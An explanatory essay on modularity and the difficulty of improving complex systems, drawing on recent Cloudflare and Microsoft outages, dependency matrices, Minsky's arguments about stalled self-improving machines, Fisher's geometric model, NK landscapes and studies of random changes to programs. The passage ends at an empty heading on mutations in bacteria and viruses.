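# Modularity, Interfaces and the Improvement of Complex Systems

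## Parts, modules and interfaces

Modularity is the division of a system into groups of parts that depend heavily on one another and only slightly on the rest. Biologists apply the idea to organisms, engineers to machines and programs, and economists to firms and supply chains. In all these fields, people expect a modular system to be easier to change, because changing one module should not affect the others. This matters most when the system already works, since a change may break it and the damage can spread to parts that nobody considered. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave this risk as a reason why machines built to improve themselves would stall, and suggested dividing them into parts that could change separately.

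*Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes an incident that shows how such damage spreads. Cloudflare's servers stand between many websites and their visitors, and its firewall holds each incoming request in memory while checking it for attacks. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, engineers began raising the amount the firewall could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Partway through, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They switched the tool off because nobody needed it just then and it had no effect on customers' traffic. Almost at once, the servers began returning errors to customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The errors lasted 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

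The testing tool was implemented as a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The engineers disabled it with a killswitch, a mechanism they had used many times but never on a rule of this type. The program skipped the rule as intended. But later code, which collected the results, was written on the assumption that every rule of this type would have produced a result. This rule had not, so the request failed. The mistake had been in the code for years. A newer version of the program, written in a different programming language, did not contain it, so customers on that version were unaffected.

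### Systems and what they consist of

Each piece of this story is simple. The faulty code, which Cloudflare printed in its report, is three lines long, but nobody had worked out how those lines would behave together with a killswitch on that one type of rule. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped to found artificial intelligence research, had this sort of difficulty in mind when he wrote about complex systems. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave no formal definition of a complex system. Roughly, he meant one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that someone who knows every part and the laws of their interaction still can't easily infer what the whole will do. Simon thought this inference was hard in practice, not that wholes contain some mysterious extra ingredient.

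A *part* is whatever piece one decides not to divide further. Simon admitted that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, since one biologist treats the cell as the basic unit and another a protein molecule. A *link* runs from one part to another when a change to the first can alter how the second works. At Cloudflare, the code that collected results depended on the rule having run, but the rule could run without that code, so the link ran only from the rule to the code. A *side effect* is an effect of a change on some part or function other than the one it was meant to alter, such as websites failing because someone switched off a testing tool.

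In *Structured design*, an early paper on how to divide up programs, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) described the connections between pieces of a program as paths along which changes and errors can spread. They warned of "ripple" effects, in which a change in one place causes an error in another, and fixing that error requires more changes, which cause new errors. They also noticed that some connections bind pieces more tightly than others. They considered a connection that refers to the inner workings of another piece worse than one that refers to the piece by name.

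A *module* is a group of parts with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest of the system. In lecture slides for an MIT course, Whitney (2011) distinguished two meanings of modularity. In the first, a system divides into subunits that people can deal with at least partly separately. In the second, each function of the system matches its own cluster of elements. A payroll program might have a single clear function but read and write many of the company's files, which would make it modular in the second sense but hardly in the first. The first sense is the one that matters for making changes safely.

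An *interface* is the stated set of things about a module that other modules may rely on. Everything else about the module may change. Software designers call this principle information hiding. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss described how a US Naval Research Laboratory project used it to rebuild the flight software of the A-7E, a Navy attack aircraft. Each module was assigned to one programmer or team, and the design specified what each team could assume about the other modules. The project aimed to let any mixture of old and new versions of the modules run together as long as the interfaces stayed the same, which is a good test of any interface. The project was far from complete when they wrote, so they could still only hope to achieve this.

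They expected to have hundreds of modules, too many for a maintainer to search one by one, so they put small modules inside larger ones, with three at the top. Simon calls this kind of arrangement a *hierarchy*, meaning a system of subsystems that themselves consist of subsystems, down to whatever level one treats as elementary. The word suggests a chain of command, but Simon's definition deliberately doesn't require one subsystem to control another. A book is a hierarchy in his sense, with its chapters, sections and paragraphs, and so is an animal with its organs, tissues and cells.

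### Proposing, testing and keeping a change

A change has three steps: someone or something proposes it, a test follows, and the change is kept or dropped. Simon described problem solving this way. A mathematician looking for a proof tries a transformation, checks whether the result looks closer to the goal, and then pursues that line or drops it. Simon called this selective trial and error, and thought that evolution worked in much the same way.

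The steps should be kept apart because each can go wrong without the others. In November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to its gateway servers, the machines through which traffic enters its network (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update had passed its load tests and had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Then Teams traffic moved onto the servers that also carried email, while an unrelated fault had taken nearly 14% of their capacity out of service. Servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy servers, and those hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers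 were unresponsive.

Microsoft's change passed its tests but was still harmful, and it was hard to remove. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that rolling back recent updates had no effect because the bug had gone unnoticed for months. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Cloudflare, by contrast, sent its change to every server within seconds without first trying it on a small group, but it could undo the change quickly once the errors appeared.

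Proposals can also arrive faster than anyone can test them. Microsoft's outage was one of several within about a week. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that the US government saw no sign of a connection. AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies are struggling to patch them all before attackers exploit them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, who says that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He still thinks patching is worth the disruption, just as closing a bridge to repair a crack is better than letting it collapse. It is less clear how many of that week's outages came from hurried patches. For the banks, the evidence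 for that link comes from a senator's spokesperson and a newspaper's account of what chief executives told Congress.

### Random changes and planned ones

A *random change* is one made without regard to whether it will help. Genetic mutation is the usual example. A planned change is made in the expectation of a particular benefit. Every change described so far was planned by competent people and still did harm, because a plan covers only the effects that the planner foresees.

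An even clearer case occurred at Cloudflare two weeks before the killswitch incident. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables they already had access to. The change was meant to make the database more secure and reliable, and the permissions changed as intended. Elsewhere in the company, a program queried that database every five minutes to build a file for the module that distinguishes automated visitors from human ones. The query relied on an old assumption that the results would list the columns of only one database. After the change, the results included a second database as well, and the file filled up with duplicates. The module normally used about 60 entries and had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software that read it failed, and most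 traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

That assumption linked the module to the database, though nobody had stated it in any interface. Nobody had chosen the database change with the module in mind, so for the module it might as well have been random. It therefore makes sense to treat the unforeseen effects of a planned change like random changes. The comparison is imperfect because engineers avoid disturbing the links they know about, so their side effects come mostly through links they don't know about, and those may be the hardest to trace. Cloudflare's staff at first mistook the November failure for an attack. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini about the same problem with hurried patches: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches."

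### Twelve parts, arranged in two ways

A system of twelve parts, named A1 to A4, B1 to B4 and C1 to C4, is small enough that we can count its dependencies. In the first version, every part depends on every other, so the letters do not mark separate groups.

Engineers record such facts in a *dependency matrix*, which they usually call a design structure matrix. Its rows and columns are the parts, and its marks show which part depends on which. Don Steward published the first one in 1981, according to *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*, an introduction from the community of researchers who work with these tables. Conventions for reading them differ. Under the convention in jDSM's *About DSMs*, a mark in row *i* and column *j* means that part *i* depends on part *j*, so the marks in a part's column show everything that a change to that part can directly affect.

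| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| A2 | × | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| A3 | × | × | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| A4 | × | × | × | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| B1 | × | × | × | × | – | × | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| B2 | × | × | × | × | × | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
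| B3 | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | × | × | × | × | × |
| B4 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| C1 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| C2 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | × | × |
| C3 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | × |
| C4 | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – |

Every column holds 11 marks, so a change to any part can directly affect all 11 others. Stevens and colleagues pointed out that *M* parts form *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs, so the whole table, with 12 parts, holds 12 × 11 = 132 marks.

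Stevens and colleagues showed how programmers can produce a system like this without meaning to. If several pieces of a program share a common store of data, the store couples each piece to all the others, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Changing the length of one item can affect pieces that never use it. Each shared item also adds a path in each direction between every two pieces, along which an error can spread. Three pieces that share 25 items have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths, and twelve pieces sharing the same items would have 3,300.

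In the second version, the same twelve parts form three modules of four. Inside a module, every part still depends on every other. Only three links connect the modules: B1 relies on A4, C1 relies on B4, and A1 relies on C4. The fourth part of each module carries its interface, and other modules may rely only on that interface. Circles mark the links between modules.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
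|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | × | × | × | | | | | | | | ○ |
| A2 | × | – | × | × | | | | | | | | |
| A3 | × | × | – | × | | | | | | | | |
| A4 | × | × | × | – | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | | | | ○ | – | × | × | × | | | | |
| B2 | | | | | × | – | × | × | | | | |
| B3 | | | | | × | × | – | × | | | | |
| B4 | | | | | × | × | × | – | | | | |
| C1 | | | | | | | | ○ | – | × | × | × |
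| C2 | | | | | | | | | × | – | × | × |
| C3 | | | | | | | | | × | × | – | × |
| C4 | | | | | | | | | × | × | × | – |

Nine of the columns now hold 3 marks each. The columns for A4, B4 and C4 hold 4 each because of the interface link, so the table holds 39 in total. A change to B2 can directly affect only B1, B3 and B4. A change to B4 can also affect C1, but only if it alters something C1 may rely on.

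The modules are easy to see because the rows are in a convenient order. If the names were shuffled, the same 39 marks would look scattered. Engineers who start from a real product have to find a useful order themselves. *different dsm types* describes how they do this for a car's climate-control system, swapping rows and columns until the marks cluster along the diagonal. Reordering doesn't change the product, and it wouldn't reveal any clusters in the first table, which looks the same in any order.

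Plain marks don't show how strong each link is. In 1962 Simon drew a similar table, also with three groups, but he filled it with numbers that were large inside the groups and small or zero outside them. He called such a system nearly decomposable because its groups are almost independent. Link strength matters because changes can also spread indirectly, and the counts of 11 and 3 include only direct effects. In the second version, a change to A1 could disturb A4, which could disturb B1, and so on around the ring until all twelve parts were affected. How far the change spreads depends on how much of it each link passes on.

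In *The Design Structure Matrix*, Browning counts the ability to modify a system with minimal disruption among the benefits of modularity. The two tables make this plausible, but they don't show how large the benefit is. The second arrangement also has 93 fewer links than the first, and some of the missing links might have been useful. A system keeps improving only while a person or process can find changes that help it more than they harm it, and such changes may get harder to find as the system improves. To what extent does the second arrangement keep a system improvable when the first would not?

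## Minsky's objection to self-improving machines

Minsky came to this question through a long line of learning machines that had stopped learning. The idea behind them goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer. In 1950 Turing estimated that about sixty people as productive as himself could write a program equal to an adult mind in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program more like a child's mind and then teach it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that the teaching would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the work of programming the adult mind directly.

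Minsky used the name "baby-machine" for a program that would start by learning in simple ways and later develop more powerful ones, until it became intelligent. In *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) wrote that several projects had already tried this, and that each system "made progress at first but eventually stopped extending itself." One example was AM, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering mathematical ideas. Minsky suspected that the programs had usually stalled because they never developed good new ways to represent what they knew. He also warned that a program that adds new rules too recklessly will accumulate irrelevant ones and get worse. After considering alternatives, such as letting programs mutate and compete, he concluded that the earlier learning schemes had all tapered off because they could not overcome three general problems.

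### Three reasons for getting stuck

Minsky's *Optimization Paradox* is the claim that the better a system already works, the more likely each change is to make it worse. This isn't very paradoxical if we picture all the possible versions of a system as a landscape, where height represents performance and neighbouring points differ by one small change. Many steps lead upward from halfway up a hill, but every step from the summit leads down. Minsky added in a note that there may be a higher peak some distance away, but the system may have to get worse for a while before reaching it.

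The *Investment Principle* is the claim that the better a method works, the more people (or machines) rely on it and the less they develop alternatives. In one of Minsky's versions, a new technique is hard to appreciate because it gives worse results than the familiar one until the learner becomes proficient. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will type more slowly during the first weeks of learning to use all ten, and may well give up. *Resourcefulness* (Minsky, 2005), another draft chapter, adds that the familiar method can gain strength with use until people neglect a newer one, even after being told it is better. This problem can arise even if no change breaks anything.

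The third claim is that the more the parts of a system interact, the more likely each change is to have serious side effects. The 2005 draft calls this the "Parallel Processing Paradox", a confusing name because parallel processing usually means doing several things at once. In *The Self*, another draft chapter, Minsky (2005) used "Parallel Paradox" for a different problem: if a mind splits a large job into parts and works on them all at once, each part may lack resources it needs. He probably renamed the claim about side effects before the book came out in 2006. Kerr (2008), in *minsky 6*, a reader's notes on the chapter, listed it as "The Complexity Barrier", but he linked to both the book and the draft, so his notes don't show which one used that name. *Interaction problem* is a plainer label. Cloudflare had an interaction problem when switching off an internal testing tool made customers'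 websites fail.

### The steps of the argument

Minsky's reasoning was brief, and it is easier to examine when laid out in steps:

1. A self-improving system changes its own workings and keeps the changes that make it perform better.
2. The better it already works, the more likely each change is to make it worse (the Optimization Paradox).
3. The better its present methods work, the more it relies on them and the less it develops others (the Investment Principle).
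4. The more its parts interact, the more likely each change is to have serious side effects (the interaction problem).
5. As the system improves, its parts interact more.
6. Therefore, the better the system gets, the harder it becomes to find further improvements.

Minsky didn't state step 5, but step 4 does little to support the conclusion without it. A system whose parts interacted heavily from the start would be hard to change, but it wouldn't get harder to change over time. Interactions make improvement *progressively* harder only if improvement itself adds more of them. It often does, because a common way to improve a machine is to add a part that works with the existing ones. But an engineer can also improve a machine by removing links between parts, so step 5 describes a tendency that good design might counteract.

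Minsky's argument concludes that improvement gets harder, which is a much weaker claim than that it must stop. If one change in ten helps at first and later only one in a thousand does, a machine that can by then test changes a hundred times as fast will still find helpful ones at the old rate. Under the same premises, then, improvement could slow down, hold steady or speed up, depending on how fast the system can propose and test changes and how much each success is worth. Minsky wrote only that a system "may find" improvement increasingly hard, and he rejected only baby-machines that start "from scratch". He thought a human baby is born with intricate machinery for learning new ways to think, and he invited anyone who disagreed to try teaching a kitten to do calculus or dress itself.

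Minsky had once sounded more hopeful. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes him as predicting that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once people have devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". That prediction is compatible with his later view if one stresses the word "genuine", since by 2005 he thought existing programs lacked what they needed to keep improving.

Harmful changes don't have to stop progress, because a system can reject them. Minsky pointed out that evolution does far more work rejecting bad changes than selecting good ones. If a test catches a harmful change, only the time spent on it is lost. If the test misses it, the change stays, and later changes may come to depend on it. The interaction problem is therefore more troublesome than the Optimization Paradox, because side effects tend to appear where nobody is testing. Microsoft's faulty update passed its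 load tests and did its damage only months later. Minsky similarly wrote that almost every change to a large complex system introduces mistakes that stay hidden until the system moves to a somewhat different environment.

Minsky offered little evidence for the argument as a whole. He made it in a few paragraphs, hedged with phrases like "it seems to me", and measured nothing. His three reasons could explain why the projects stalled, but so could slow computers and too little data. Testing the interaction problem would require comparing how long two versions of the same learner kept improving, one with many links between its parts and one with few, and Minsky described no such comparison.

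### Separate organs

Minsky thought that a machine could keep developing only if it had ways to protect itself against changes with too many side effects. He suggested splitting it into parts that can evolve separately. He speculated that most living things evolved as assemblies of organs for this reason. An organ, as he used the word, is a module, a part with fewer external connections, so changes inside it do less harm outside. He thought the same pressure might explain why the resources in our brains are grouped into more or less separate centres.

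In his talk notes *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky (2008) called this insulation and gave an example from electronics. A flip-flop is a small circuit, usually made of transistors, that stays in one of two states and can therefore store a 0 or a 1. Transistors have many physical properties, but these don't affect the rest of the computer as long as the flip-flop holds its value. Because the stored value is the interface, an engineer could replace the transistors with a different kind without changing the programs. Minsky conjectured that cortical columns, small groups of nerve cells in the brain's outer layer, insulate our higher mental functions in a similar way.

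This remedy addresses the interaction problem. In the twelve-part system, a change to part B2 could directly affect eleven other parts in the first arrangement but only three in the second.

Separating the modules does less to address the Optimization Paradox. If B2 already works as well as any small change could make it work, changing it will make it worse, however few links it has. The separation only keeps some of the harm from reaching the other modules. It also makes testing easier, because an engineer can try a change to one module without having to work out the effects of a simultaneous change to another.

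Modularity leaves the Investment Principle mostly intact, because someone whose module works well has every reason to keep using it. Overcoming this problem takes a willingness to perform badly for a time, which Minsky discussed separately under the name "Adventurousness". He thought that people who keep learning radically new skills have somehow trained themselves to enjoy being confused and awkward. Someone would still have to want to replace the module, but modularity might at least make the awkward period less disruptive, because a team could develop a clumsy replacement while keeping the old module in service.

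### Machines that examine themselves

In *Resourcefulness*, Minsky gave another explanation for why the baby-machines stalled, which he called the main one. Most of their designers had represented knowledge as numbers, typically the strengths of connections in a network. He called a single number "opaque" because it doesn't show where it came from. The number 12 might be 5 plus 7 or 27 minus 15, and it might be a count of eggs in a nest or a grandchild's age. A machine that represented apples this way might recognise one, but it couldn't reason about it. Minsky preferred semantic networks, in which each link has a label such as "part of" or "supports", so that other processes in the machine can use the link's meaning.

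If he was right, opacity would make the other problems worse. A system that can't work out why its methods succeed has no good way to predict which changes will help, so its changes will be closer to random. But the explanation doesn't fit all of his cases. AM represented its concepts with symbols, and it stalled anyway. He also expected large neural networks to "never develop much cleverness", but they have since far exceeded that expectation.

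In *The Self*, Minsky worried that a mind that could change how it works would risk destroying itself. If one way of thinking gained control over the process that decides which methods deserve credit for a success, it could give itself the credit and grow without limit. A process that controlled pleasure and pain might suppress hunger until the person starved. Minsky suggested that these dangers could be why brains evolved as many partly separate systems, and why limiting how far a mind can examine itself may have had advantages.

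Minsky's examples of danger are nearly all about control rather than inspection. This may reconcile the two chapters, since in one a machine stalls when it can't examine itself and in the other it may be safer for the same reason. A process that can read how credit was assigned, but can't alter it, has no way to reward itself. A designer could therefore let the parts of a machine inspect one another freely and still restrict which parts can change which. Minsky also mentioned a less drastic safeguard, which is that when a system in the brain fails, the brain may still have an earlier version to fall back on.

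Parts can also be too separate. Minsky (2008) complained in a talk that AI had grown only linearly or more slowly, because nobody could add to anyone else's system and "you can't put two together". He had already written in *Smart Machines*, his chapter in John Brockman's *The Third Culture* (1995, later reproduced on the website Edge), that it was still almost impossible to get two AI programs to cooperate. A change to one of those programs could not harm the others, but an improvement to one did not help them either. They lacked interfaces, and Minsky hoped that a shared architecture would let many people contribute parts to the same machine. His remedy therefore needs enough links between the organs for one to benefit from another's improvement.

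### The bootstrap fallacy

Many other AI researchers shared Minsky's doubts. Hall described their view that the idea of a machine able to improve itself without limit is a fallacy, the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt to build one had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. He agreed that many particular machines had this limit, but wanted to know whether all possible machines did.

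One argument for the sceptics was that many animal species learn, but each only up to a clear limit. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, and human beings don't improve themselves at a runaway pace either. Another argument was that, in half a century of work, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area fixed in advance, while the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, another of Lenat's programs, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but even they stalled.

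Hall's last argument for the sceptics concerned *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some conclusions over others. Every learner needs one, because any set of examples fits many rules. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but it narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited. The Investment Principle describes a similar trade-off, in which the habits that make someone good at a task also keep them from finding a better way to do it.

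On the other side, Hall pointed out that engineers had never built a manufacturing system that could reproduce itself, yet living cells do. Repeated failure to build something is therefore weak evidence that it can't exist. He reported that the mathematician John von Neumann had begun studying self-reproduction because he was looking for machines capable of open-ended improvement, which could get past what he called the "complexity barrier". Minsky's third claim has the same name but is about a different idea, that side effects become more likely as parts interact more.

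Hall also took hope from evolution. As organisms become more complex, the number of possible variations grows, so evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that some technique must keep narrowing the search as complexity increases. He didn't say what the technique was, but Minsky's organs are one candidate.

Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may become set in their ways, but he saw no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because individuals often have the wrong bias but a community can try many until one fits. Hall reasoned that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would require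 a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than some people feared. His case for a slow takeoff rested partly on the expectation that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

Even if Hall is right about science, Minsky's conclusion could still hold. The number of scientists has grown enormously, and their instruments have improved, so science could have kept advancing while each discovery became harder to make. Science also has some of the structure that Minsky recommended. One researcher can pursue an odd idea without spoiling anyone else's work, and others can use the result if it succeeds. Science can also counter the Investment Principle, because newcomers have spent less time on the old methods, and mavericks like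 Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift, will sometimes work on an alternative that their field has dismissed. A single machine has no such newcomers unless its designers provide them. How soon it stalls will then depend largely on how quickly helpful changes become rare as it improves.

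## Why most random changes make a good system worse

Helpful changes can quickly become rare as a system improves. Suppose a machine has twelve dials, each with ten settings, only one of which is right, and the machine works better the more dials are right. There are 12 × 9 = 108 ways to turn one dial to a different setting. If six dials are right, 6 of these changes help, 54 do harm, and 48 make no difference because they move a wrong dial to another wrong setting. If eleven dials are right, 1 change helps and 99 do harm, and if all twelve are right, every change does harm.

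As the machine improves, a random change is more likely to spoil something because more of the dials are already right, not because they have become more delicate. This is about the simplest form of Minsky's Optimization Paradox, and it holds even if the parts don't interact. But real parts are usually better or worse by degrees, and a real change often alters several things at once.

### Fisher's geometric model

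In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and a founder of population genetics, described a model that allows for both. His description took up no more than a page, and biologists seldom used the model until the 1990s (Tenaillon 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*).

Suppose that an organism has *n* traits, such as the length of its legs and the thickness of its coat, and that each trait has an ideal value. With two traits, we can draw the organism and the ideal as two points on a map. With *n* traits, the map has *n* dimensions. The organism's distance from the ideal is *z*, and a smaller *z* means a better organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, which almost always changes every trait at least slightly.

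Let *θ* be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction straight towards the ideal. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the mutation is *z*² + *r*² − 2*zr* cos *θ*. This is smaller than *z*² exactly when

cos *θ* > *r*/(2*z*).

To improve the system, a mutation therefore has to point at least a little towards the ideal, and a large mutation has to point there more accurately than a small one.

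How often does a random direction do this? The squared cosines of the angles between a direction and the *n* axes add up to 1, so on average each is 1/*n*. The cosine of *θ* is therefore typically about 1/√*n* in size, which means that in a space of many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one we want. Simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) show that once *n* reaches about ten, √*n* cos *θ* follows the normal bell curve closely. This gives

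chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For changes of size *r* = 0.1, the formula gives these chances:

| Number of traits (*n*) | Distance *z* = 1 | Distance *z* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 38% |
| 100 | 31% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3.5 million | effectively zero |

Comparing the two columns in a row shows the Optimization Paradox. The changes are the same size in both, but the organism on the right is half as far from its ideal. This makes improvements only slightly rarer for an organism with ten traits, but about seventy times rarer for one with a thousand.

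The chance that a change helps never exceeds one half, and approaches it only for very small changes. Fisher compared this to a microscope in focus. A hard knock to the lenses will almost certainly blur the image, but a nudge much smaller than the finest adjustment its maker or user would make is about as likely to sharpen it as to blur it. In the formula, a change has a reasonable chance of helping only if *r* is no bigger than roughly *z*/√*n*, so this limit shrinks as the system improves and as it gains traits.

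The table may even overstate how often mutations help complex organisms, because it keeps *r* fixed as *n* grows. If each mutation instead shifts every trait by a typical amount, the total step also grows with the number of traits. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) notes that this second version appears to have more empirical support. Both versions let a mutation disturb every trait at once, whereas in a modular organism it might disturb only a few.

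### The cost of complexity

Fisher's formula gives the chance that a mutation helps, but the speed of improvement also depends on how much it helps and whether it survives. In 2000 the evolutionary biologist Allen Orr put these together. A helpful mutation starts out in a single individual, which may die without offspring for unrelated reasons, so most helpful mutations disappear. If a mutation raises fitness by a small fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is only about 2*s*. Multiplying the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that it then spreads and the average progress when it does, Orr obtained

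rate of increase in fitness ≈ −(4*r*²/*n*) · *M*(*x*) · *w* ln *w*.

Here *w* is fitness on a scale from 0 to 1, so ln *w* is negative and the rate is positive. Time is measured in mutations, *x* is Fisher's *r*√*n*/2*z*, and *M* is a function that falls as *x* rises. A larger *n* therefore slows adaptation both through the division by *n* and through *M*. Orr called this the *cost of complexity*. Tenaillon describes it as a triple cost, because in a complex organism fewer mutations help, those that help are less likely to survive, and those that survive bring less progress.

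Complexity slows improvement much more than the table shows. When *n* goes from 10 to 1,000, with *z* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the chance of improvement falls by a factor of about 8, but Orr's formula makes adaptation about 2,000 times slower. Part of this slowdown applies only to living things, since an engineer who finds a helpful change doesn't normally lose it by accident. Even if every helpful change is kept, progress per change tried still falls by a factor of about 130.

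Very small mutations are the most likely to help, but they don't solve this. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura had pointed out that most of them get lost because their benefits are slight, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. In Orr's model, the best size is at *x* ≈ 0.95, where about 17% of mutations help. An organism with four times as many traits does best with mutations half as large, and still adapts sixteen times more slowly.

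### Why interactions trap a search

So far, the landscape has had a single summit, and a search that accepted only improvements could always get closer to it by taking small enough steps. Hwang and colleagues show that such a search can get stuck when it can only combine mutations from a fixed list. Suppose a trait is 1.0 short of its ideal value, mutation A adds 0.8 and mutation B adds 0.9. A alone leaves the trait 0.2 short. Adding B then overshoots by 0.7, and removing A makes the trait 1.0 short again. An organism that acquires A first is therefore stuck, although B alone would have left the trait only 0.1 short. Because this can happen with only one trait, Hwang and colleagues warn against using the number of traits to measure how rugged a landscape is.

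Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, designed the *NK model* to study ruggedness. A system has *N* parts, each with two possible settings. Each part's contribution to the system's performance depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other parts. In the version that *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) describes, every combination of those settings gets a random contribution between 0 and 1. We can take the system's performance to be the average of its parts' contributions.

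If *K* = 0, each part has one setting that is better whatever the others do. A search can improve the parts one at a time, in any order, and will always reach the only peak. *K* = *N* − 1 is the other extreme and describes the first twelve-part system, where every part depends on every other. Changing one part gives all twelve a new random contribution, so the neighbours of an excellent version are no better on average than any other version. A version is a *local peak* if it outperforms all twelve of its neighbours. The chance of this is 1 in 13, since the version and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the best of the thirteen. There are 2¹² = 4,096 versions, so the expected number of local peaks is about 315. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives this calculation for a system of any size.

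The difference is larger with a thousand parts. Without interactions, a search starting from a random version makes about 500 improvements before it reaches a peak. With full interaction it makes about seven, because each improvement roughly halves the number of neighbours that are better still. If the search with full interaction always moves to the best neighbour, it takes only about 1.7 steps, according to Nowak and Krug, however large the system is.

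The search also ends at a lower performance. Without interactions, each part ends up with the better of two random contributions, which averages 0.67. With full interaction, the performance of any version is the average of a thousand random numbers, so it is almost always close to 0.5. A search that stops after about seven steps has compared only a few thousand versions, and it ends at about 0.53. Much better versions exist among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, but no series of improvements leads to them from where the search stopped. A search may have to accept a change for the worse to reach them, as Minsky pointed out and *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* also notes.

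This gives Minsky's interaction problem a precise form, and researchers have used the NK model well beyond biology. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) lists fields ranging from evolutionary computation to management science. But the model draws contributions at random, which is a harsh assumption because a real machine with one altered part usually resembles the original. Tenaillon also objects that separate populations on a landscape with many peaks of different heights should get stuck at different levels of fitness, but in most evolution experiments they reach similar levels.

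### Random changes to real programs

One wrong character can stop a program from running, so programs might be close to the fully interacting extreme. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested this on 22 programs: 14 ordinary working programs, such as web servers and compression tools, four from a standard collection for research on testing, and four short sorting programs. They made one random change at a time, copying a piece of code to another place, deleting a piece, or swapping two pieces. They did this both in the source code that programmers write and in the low-level instructions that the computer runs, with at least 200 distinct variants for each program, type of change and level. Then they ran the program's own tests on each variant.

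On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test, and even the least robust combination of program and code level had a pass rate of 21.2%. The changes in these passing variants are called *neutral changes* because they leave the measured behaviour as it was.

A weak set of tests would make many harmful changes look neutral. Schulte and colleagues therefore changed only code that at least one test ran, but a test can run a line without checking everything the line does. The tests of the working programs ran about 38% of the code on average, and 43.7% of those programs' variants passed. For the sorting programs, whose tests ran all of the code, 26.7% passed. Poor testing probably accounts for some of this gap, although the programs also differed in other ways. The researchers also read 35 neutral variants of one sorting program, bubble sort, and found that all 35 still sorted correctly.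 Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't matter, and six did redundant work.

In the larger programs, nobody checked that the changes that passed the test suite were harmless. Those changes could still have slowed the programs, increased their memory use or worsened their behaviour on untested inputs. Microsoft's faulty gateway update had also passed its tests. The tests couldn't reveal improvements either, because the original programs already passed them all.

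Over 60% of the variants that Schulte and colleagues tested failed, though they concluded that software is far less brittle than people believe. Their conclusion holds for the share of changes that do nothing. When they required bubble sort only to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of variants passed. So more than half of all the variants ran to the end but failed the real tests, and that damage is harder to notice than a crash.

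### Mutations in bacteria and viruses

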